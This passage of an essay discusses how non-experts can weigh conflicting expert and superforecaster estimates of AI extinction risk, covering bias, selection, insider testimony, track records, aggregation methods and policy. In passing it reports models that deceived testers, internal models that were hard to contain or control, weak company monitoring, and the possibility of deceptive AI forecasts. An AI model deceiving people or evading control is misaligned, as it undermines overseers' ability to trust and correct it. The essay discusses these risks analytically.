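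AI developers have a much larger financial stake than most scientists. They have a strong reason to play the danger down, because governments might restrict or ban their products if the public came to believe the technology might kill a tenth of humanity. They may also have reasons to exaggerate it. Marc Andreessen suspects them of hoping for rules that shut out competitors. Warning that AI could end the world may also impress investors, because it implies that the company's technology is extremely powerful. The desire for prestige can bias researchers either way, since they may want credit for a great invention or for having the courage to warn about it.

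When an interest could bias someone's estimate in either direction, a non-expert can't correct for it by raising or lowering the estimate. It is sensible to give the person's general opinion less weight and pay more attention to statements that would harm them if false, or that they would rather not make. A company that publishes a test in which its own model deceived people has given better evidence than a chief executive who mentions a 20% chance of doom in an interview.

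Safety researchers also have careers to protect. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to outsiders to compete for money, and that novices find this especially hard to detect because everyone in the field shares the bias. A safety researcher who concluded that the danger was negligible might lose grants, colleagues and a sense of purpose. Money is probably the weakest of these pressures, since many safety researchers could find well-paid work building AI.

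Academic researchers compete for grants too, and some take money from AI companies. Superforecasters have little to gain financially from either answer, though they may want to protect a reputation for being level-headed. The particle physicists who reviewed the safety of colliders had a comparable stake in them, but their main conclusion was probably right. Someone's interests are a reason to check their work, but they don't show that the work is wrong.

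### Who joins the field in the first place?

Selection can produce the same pattern as bias even if everyone is honest. Suppose that only people who already put the risk of AI catastrophe above 5% become safety researchers, and that they keep their opinions. The median estimate in the field will then be above 5% whether the true risk is one in a million or one in two.

Self-selection can raise a field's median estimate of risk even if some unworried people also join. Imagine 1,000 students who have just heard about AI risk, of whom 850 put it at 1% and 150 put it at 10%. Their median estimate is 1%. If 20% of the worried students join the field but only 2% of the others do, the field gains 30 worried members and 17 unworried ones. The median among these new members is 10%, even though none of them has learned anything more about the risk.

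Departures can also skew a group's typical estimate. If a safety researcher studies the problem for five years, decides that the risk is 1% and changes jobs, the field's median estimate stays high. Someone at a company that builds AI who becomes more worried about the risk might leave too. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, urged this in an October 2026 post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If the most worried employees took his advice, the typical estimate inside the companies would fall, even though the danger had not changed.

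Superforecasters were selected too, for their accuracy on short-range questions, where expecting little change is often correct. This selection may have favoured people who expect the world to change slowly, which would lower their estimates of AI risk whether or not those estimates are right.

Philosophers have argued over a similar case for years. *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports a 2009 survey in which more than 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards the view that God exists, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Believers can say that the people who know the arguments best find them convincing, while sceptics can reply that religious people are more likely to choose the subject. The figures fit both explanations, just as high risk estimates among safety researchers could reflect either their knowledge of the arguments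 or who chooses the field.

The sceptic's reply weakens the evidence for God's existence without providing evidence against it. Other philosophers may be atheists partly because they have never studied the arguments closely. Safety researchers are also self-selected, which gives a novice a reason to discount their median estimate of the risk, but not to adopt the median estimate of people who have ignored the subject.

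Selection also doesn't affect all of a field's knowledge. Ballantyne reports that atheist, agnostic and religious philosophers of religion all accuse the biologist Richard Dawkins of attacking weak versions of the arguments for God. A religious bias can't easily explain why the atheists agree. A novice can look for similar agreement between AI specialists who fear a catastrophe and those who don't. For example, if both groups say that a particular test can't detect hidden goals in an AI system, selection probably doesn't explain their agreement.

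Tracking how people change their minds after joining the field would be even more useful. Researchers could record people's risk estimates when they enter AI safety and ask everyone again five years later, including those who have left. If newcomers with high and low estimates moved towards the same figure, this would suggest that they were learning something, or at least influencing one another.

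### What have insiders seen?

Some people have evidence that the public doesn't. Goldman compares a novice to a juror who has to decide which of two eyewitnesses to believe. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Employees of AI companies are like witnesses who were there, because they can use unreleased models and read unpublished test results.

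In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to an October article in Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

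A non-expert can separate what these claimants saw from what they concluded. Robinson was in a good position to see how OpenAI handled safety, so his account of its culture is useful evidence, though it is one person's view and the company disputes it. Coxon could observe how Anthropic behaved but had less opportunity to observe OpenAI, and any claim about extinction is a prediction. Hubinger's two statements are compatible because they concern different things. He can test current models, but his estimate for the next decade depends on models that nobody has built and on how people will respond to them.

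Giving up a job at a successful company is good evidence that someone is sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, since sincere people are often wrong. Non-experts also hear about the employees who resign in protest but not about those who think the danger is small and stay. In a company with thousands of employees, a few would probably resign in alarm even if most were not worried.

That November, an Axios article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, suggested the worry had spread further. Axios reported that many employees at the two companies doubted that anyone could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold a model back, but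 that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

This is better evidence than a few resignations, because it describes events that the employees could have witnessed. But "many" is imprecise, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. Some of the employees also thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. If the secret evidence were decisive, the people who had seen it should have come closer to agreement. Much of their disagreement must come from judgement, as it does outside the companies.

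METR's October 2026 review avoids some of these problems, because METR had access to private material without working for Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR said that its best guess was the same. But it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

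METR also saw examples that were left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A non-expert can't inspect the examples but can learn from which way they changed METR's view. METR has a reason to be polite to companies because it needs them to give it access, so its criticism is more credible than praise would have been.

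The review does not support the most alarming accounts of what insiders know. METR had seen some of the hidden evidence and still thought the risk was low in July. But that judgement depended on the models' limited abilities, so it gives little reassurance about the more powerful ones that Axios described in November. Insiders and reviewers with inside access deserve more trust than anyone else on the state of present systems and on whether a company's safeguards work as advertised, but they have no private evidence about how governments would respond to a crisis in 2050.

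### Whose past forecasts were right?

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a novice can check them without knowing the subject. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who has been right about many eclipses has shown novices that astronomers know something, even if the novices can't follow the calculations.

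People can now check some forecasts of AI progress in this way, and the domain experts did better on those from the 2022 tournament. Nobody can yet check the forecasts of catastrophe, so people have looked for other evidence in the forecasters' records.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In June 2022, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people worried about AI gave Yudkowsky's very high risk estimates too much weight, and that his track record was a reason to give them less.

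Garfinkel pointed out that around 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his own small team might build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he argued that a small group might suddenly produce an AI far ahead of everyone else's, without enormous computing power. So far AI has instead improved over many years, at several competing companies that spend billions on computers.

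Readers objected that Garfinkel had mostly chosen failures. Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he had since disowned much of what he believed at that age. A fair record would also include that he took the possibility of dangerous AI seriously when most AI researchers ignored it. Some readers wanted others judged the same way, since many respected researchers had been wrong in the opposite direction by expecting little from AI for decades.

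These objections show that the post can't measure how good a forecaster Yudkowsky is compared with other people, because it relies on a handful of remembered statements, most of which had no probability attached. The nanotechnology forecast is still relevant because, as in his later warnings about AI, he expected a new technology to arrive suddenly and kill everyone unless people did something unusual to prevent it. One such mistake doesn't show that the later warnings are wrong, but it is a reason to doubt his confidence in them.

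Yudkowsky's past mistakes matter to a reader who adopts his estimate because he seems to understand the subject better than anyone else. They are mostly irrelevant to a reader who has studied his arguments and finds them convincing, because that reader isn't deferring to him. Garfinkel was writing about readers who defer, and his case against deferring to one person is stronger than any case his examples could make against Yudkowsky's arguments.

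Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon is easier to check than any of Yudkowsky's early forecasts because it gave a number and a date. Anyone who makes enough forecasts like that builds a record that a novice can compare with other people's. Goldman adds that experts with proven records can then vouch for others, as a good doctor can recommend a specialist. But a forecaster who has been right about AI test scores has shown only that they understand AI progress, so they are better able to judge who else understands it than who is right about extinction.

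## How should conflicting estimates be combined and acted on?

A non-expert who trusts both AI experts and superforecasters to some extent has two estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, 3% from the experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters. They may also have a hunch, and philosophers disagree about how much it should count. The two estimates can be merged in several ways, which give different answers.

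### Adopting an expert's view or weighing it

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski argue that people who recognise an authority should adopt the authority's view without weighing it against their own reasons. If a doctor makes fewer mistakes than you do, you make mistakes at your own, higher rate whenever you overrule the doctor. Zagzebski cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green only 75% of the time, and anyone who does that at random is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

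Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects this argument because a patient would do better still by following the doctor except when the doctor is almost certainly wrong. Zagzebski accepts that patients can stop trusting a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, but Lackey replies that they can recognise the advice as crazy only by weighing it against other things they know. Adopting an authority's view outright is also impossible when two authorities contradict each other, as they do about AI, because someone who has set aside all other evidence has no way to choose between them.

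Lackey would treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and weigh the testimony with everything else. She says a non-expert can tell which adviser explains the subject better, even without knowing which is more reliable. Picking the better explainer is useful for learning about AI risk but a poor way to choose an estimate, because people can explain a mistaken view clearly. Raz's argument is still a good warning against giving a hunch much weight just because it is one's own.

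### When equally good judges disagree

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines that you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races. After a close finish, you are confident that Horse A won, and your friend is just as confident that Horse B did. Elga thinks you should consider the two horses equally likely to have won. If it were reasonable to be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you had been right in about seventy of them and were the better judge, without having learned the result of any race.

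Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this "equal weight view" ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly, while the other misreads it and says 80%. Under equal weighting both move to 50%, so the person who reasoned well has to change as much as the one who made the mistake. If the evidence supports 30% and the two say 70% and 90%, both move to 80%, and on this view that estimate is reasonable.

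Kelly is right that two people who misjudge the evidence don't become justified in their belief by agreeing. But his advice helps only people who can assess the original evidence, and he accepts that someone who knows only the opinions of equally reliable people should weigh them equally. Most non-experts are close to that position on AI and extinction. The dispute over equal weighting matters more to a safety researcher who has studied the arguments for years and disagrees with an equally well-read colleague.

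Elga also thinks that people seldom regard their opponents as equals in political or moral disputes. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many related questions, such as whether people have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions, so she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. On this view, people should defer most to those who already share their outlook. Both sides in the 2023 study of AI risk expected to do this, the sceptics by following superforecasters and the concerned participants by following alignment researchers. Elga's reasoning permits this, but the two sides could then keep disagreeing indefinitely. A newcomer with no settled outlook has less reason to favour either side.

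Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, takes equal weight further, arguing that your own conviction should count no more than any equally able person's, and hardly at all beside a group of experts. If Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, an equally good judge, is 40% sure, both should settle on 60%. If Adam then goes a little higher because the shape of the leaves impresses him, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already part of his reason for saying 80%.

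If everyone simply deferred, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. Lewis therefore suggests keeping two probabilities, one from your own reading of the evidence and one that takes account of everybody else's. The first is usually more useful to publish. Suppose Adam's own reading gives 80%, while Beatrice's and Charlie's each give 40%. Beatrice averages hers with Adam's and publishes 60%. If Charlie then averages that 60% with Adam's 80% and his own 40%, he gets 60% rather than the 53% or so that the three original opinions would give, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

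Critics say that strong modesty is self-defeating, because most philosophers who study disagreement reject it and a modest person should defer to them. Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule and admits that this is inelegant. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concludes that any view requiring people to give ground in every dispute can lead to incoherent advice about disputes over disagreement itself, and he defends an exception for those disputes.

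A more practical difficulty is deciding which experts to defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists on the atomic bomb project would have said yes. He suggests looking at which group changes its mind after talking to the other. On the pace of AI progress, superforecasters have moved towards the experts since 2022. On extinction, neither side moved much in either study that had them debate it, so this test does not yet favour either side.

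### Averaging 0.38% and 3%

The simple average of the two estimates, 0.38% and 3%, is 1.69%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are about 262 to 1 against for the first estimate and about 32 to 1 against for the second. The square root of their product gives combined odds of about 92 to 1 against, or 1.07%.

A reader who trusts one group more can give it more weight:

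| Weight on superforecasters | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.74% | 2.45% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 90% | 0.64% | 0.47% |

In the last row, the simple average is 0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 3%, or 0.34% + 0.30%. The AI experts' estimate contributes nearly half of the total, although it has only a tenth of the weight. Someone who is 90% sure that the superforecasters are right should put the risk at about 1.7 times the superforecasters' estimate.

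The simple average is the right method for a reader who thinks that one group has the correct probability but doesn't know which. Each estimate is then weighted by the chance that its group is right. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups were judging the same evidence and each misjudged its strength by some random factor. If one group's odds were three times too high and the other's were three times too low, the two errors would cancel.

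The 2022 tournament looks more like the first case, because the two groups had different views of how the world works. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. If the superforecasters had said 0.00038%, a thousandth of their actual estimate, the simple average would have fallen only to 1.5%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.03%.

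Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that simple averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, because a few high values dominate the result. In his model, the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is more likely than not below 3%. That fairly describes which risk is most likely, but people who have to act on a risk usually need the average. Suppose an insurer thinks a house has a 90% chance of being a safe type, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of fire each year, and a 10% chance of being a dangerous type, with a 1 in 100 risk. The average risk is about 11 in 10,000, so an insurer who charged for the safe type would collect less than a tenth of what the fires cost.

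Both methods give an answer between the two estimates, which is wrong if the groups have separate evidence. Suppose they both started at 0.1%, and then each learned something different that raised its estimate, one to 0.38% and the other to 3%. Someone who knew both things should be more worried than either group. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the rule is

combined odds = (odds from group A × odds from group B) ÷ starting odds

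This gives about 10.5%. If both groups had instead started at 10% and seen reassuring evidence, the same rule would give about 0.1%, lower than either estimate. But the tournament's participants spent months reading one another's arguments, so they probably had little separate evidence left.

### Setting the weights with a test

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that sets the weights by testing the experts. Besides the real question, each expert answers test questions from the same field whose answers only the organisers know. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value 50% of the time and below the high value 95% of the time. Over 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's low-to-high range. If six do, the expert is probably overconfident.

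The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an estimate that a bridge will last between one and a thousand years gives very little information. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration is too poor gets no weight. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1.2 for information, and another scores 0.02 and 2, their products are 0.6 and 0.04. The first gets 94% of the weight, even though the second gave narrower ranges.

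To use this method on AI catastrophe, researchers would need test questions that require the same skill as the real question. Questions about AI benchmark scores test whether someone understands the pace of progress. It would be more relevant to ask about later steps towards catastrophe, such as how many people AI accidents will kill in a given year, or how long companies will take to withdraw a system after finding that it behaves dangerously. Researchers could have answers to such questions within a few years, but they would still have to assume that people who predict small accidents well also predict mass deaths well.

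In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a further obstacle to judging forecasters by their scores. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold with hardly any effect on their overall score. If the questions covered the full range of probabilities, reliably showing which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

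The numbers are so large because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. A test that asked only about one-in-a-million events would need far fewer questions. If 300 independent events each really had a 1% chance, the chance that none happened would be only 5%, so 300 uneventful results would be good evidence against the cautious forecaster. Researchers could probably find 300 very unlikely events to ask about, but not 300 that resemble an AI catastrophe.

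Even ideal weights would have a limited effect on the combined estimate. Raising the AI experts' weight from 25% to 75% moves the weighted average from 1.0% to 2.3%.

### Dividing the estimate between groups

Elga describes a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that you have been seeding the clouds. She may still be the best judge of how likely rain is after seeding, so you should adopt the estimate she would give if she knew what you know, rather than her 5%.

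A non-expert can treat AI forecasters in the same way. One group estimates the chance of rapid AI progress, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe if progress is rapid and if it is slow:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow)

The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. With a 25% chance of rapid progress, the total is

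0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

With a 50% chance it is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

A reader who learns that AI is progressing faster than expected can raise the total risk estimate without reassessing how dangerous rapid progress would be.

This two-scenario split is a simplification. Progress could fall between rapid and slow, and slow progress could speed up after 2030, when the panel's scenarios end. The 25% and 50% are illustrations, not the panel's estimates.

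The total in this calculation stays between 2% and 10% however fast AI progresses. There is a larger disagreement about the conditional risks. After the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed the same progress in AI.

Researchers could divide the conditional risk further. Lewis suggests that people work out for themselves which questions matter, then defer to the relevant experts on each. He points out that astronomers and rocket pioneers agreed on the acceleration needed to reach space, but astronomers had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build a rocket that could reach it. For AI, safety researchers could estimate whether a very capable system would resist control, and political scientists could estimate whether governments would act in time. Both groups would have to picture the same system.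 A political scientist thinking of a chatbot that misbehaves in public will be too hopeful about how governments would respond to a system that hides what it is doing.

### Should governments act on these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom in terms the public can reasonably accept, so it must be able to explain where a number came from. Insurers can point to past accidents, and scientists can use the frequency of small asteroid impacts and the physics of large ones to estimate the risk from large asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities of extinction from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory to base them on.

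The estimates also vary widely within each group. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that self-selection makes the numbers too high, even among forecasters, since people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They prefer the superforecasters' figures, if any are used, arguing that domain experts have forecast less well in the past. The scores published in 2025 weaken that argument, at least for AI progress, where the domain experts did better.

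They also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. British officials also had trouble understanding the pre-war bombing forecasts they used, but their precautions still saved lives.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who is usually right about AI progress. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, would use probabilities alongside other tools, such as planning for several scenarios. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years, but a weaker one of extinction forecasts, because nobody will ever score them.

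A stronger reply is that a government which does nothing also relies on a probability, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth. If the government will pay $1 million to prevent one death, the measure is worth its cost when

probability × 0.1 × 800 million × $1 million > $100 billion

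The measure breaks even at a probability of 0.125%. A government that accepts the other figures and still refuses to pay is acting as if the probability were lower than that. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2.13% and its AI experts at 12%, so on these assumptions both groups should support the measure. If it cost $5 trillion, it would break even at 6.25%, and only the AI experts should support it.

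Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the "tenth" is as much a guess as the probability. They also hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This argument is more persuasive against a ban on building AI than against spending public money on tests. They warn that someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad can use any probability above zero to justify any measure. The calculation above avoids this problem by treating the harm from the catastrophe as large but finite.

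One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an event with no precedent. Another reader noted that policymakers need an estimate of how much a measure would change the risk, which a single overall probability doesn't provide. A forecaster may say 0.38% because they expect governments to take precautions. It would then be circular for a government to cite that figure as a reason not to take them.

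In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They now expect AI to play a larger role in the future, but slowing it down is still not their main defence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, centred on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

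People who disagree about the probability of extinction can often agree on measures that improve resilience, such as backup systems for electricity grids and better detection of new diseases, because these would also be useful in ordinary emergencies. They would help less against a disaster that left nobody to recover, and a government still has to decide how much to spend on them. The probability of extinction matters less to that decision for the first, cheap measures than for the expensive ones.

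### Could AI forecasters settle the disagreement?

By mid-2026, the best AI forecasting systems and the best human forecasters performed too similarly on short-run questions to be clearly ranked, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Most of these systems are a general AI model inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest with about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI system came third.

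The systems are also quick and cheap. One took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, citing 212 sources. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two systems may have relied on similar models and many of the same web pages, so their estimates shouldn't count as independent.

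Good Judgment is more sceptical of AI forecasting in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where data are plentiful, but AI does worse on geopolitical questions with little data. The test also compares new systems with superforecasters' results from 2024, and if enough systems are tested, one may eventually beat those results by luck.

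Forecasting an AI catastrophe is very different from forecasting weather or sport, because neither human forecasters nor the AI systems have had feedback on catastrophes. The AI systems may also repeat what people have already said. A system that searches the web for the risk of extinction will probably find the tournament's 0.38% and 3%, and a reader who then averages its answer with those two figures will count them twice, as Charlie did with Adam's opinion. If the danger is that AI systems might deceive people, a system that did so could also give misleading forecasts about AI.

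Two AI systems consulted for the Astral Codex Ten post gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by checks on data centres. The post's author, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what the systems were good at, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged a cherished view. The doubt is reasonable, but anyone who thought an AI system's estimate of extinction risk was too high or too low could use the same excuse to reject it.

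In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Forecasting contests over the next year or two should show whether they were right. Even if AI systems far outperform the best people on such questions, someone would still have to show that the skill carries over to longer-range and less familiar questions.

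Researchers could test that without waiting until 2100 by training a system only on texts written before 1933, for example, and asking it about atomic energy, aerial bombing and rockets. This would produce a long-range track record within weeks, which no human forecaster can offer. But the system would have far less text to learn from than current models, and any later text that slipped into its training data could reveal the answers. The test would also cover only dangers that people survived.
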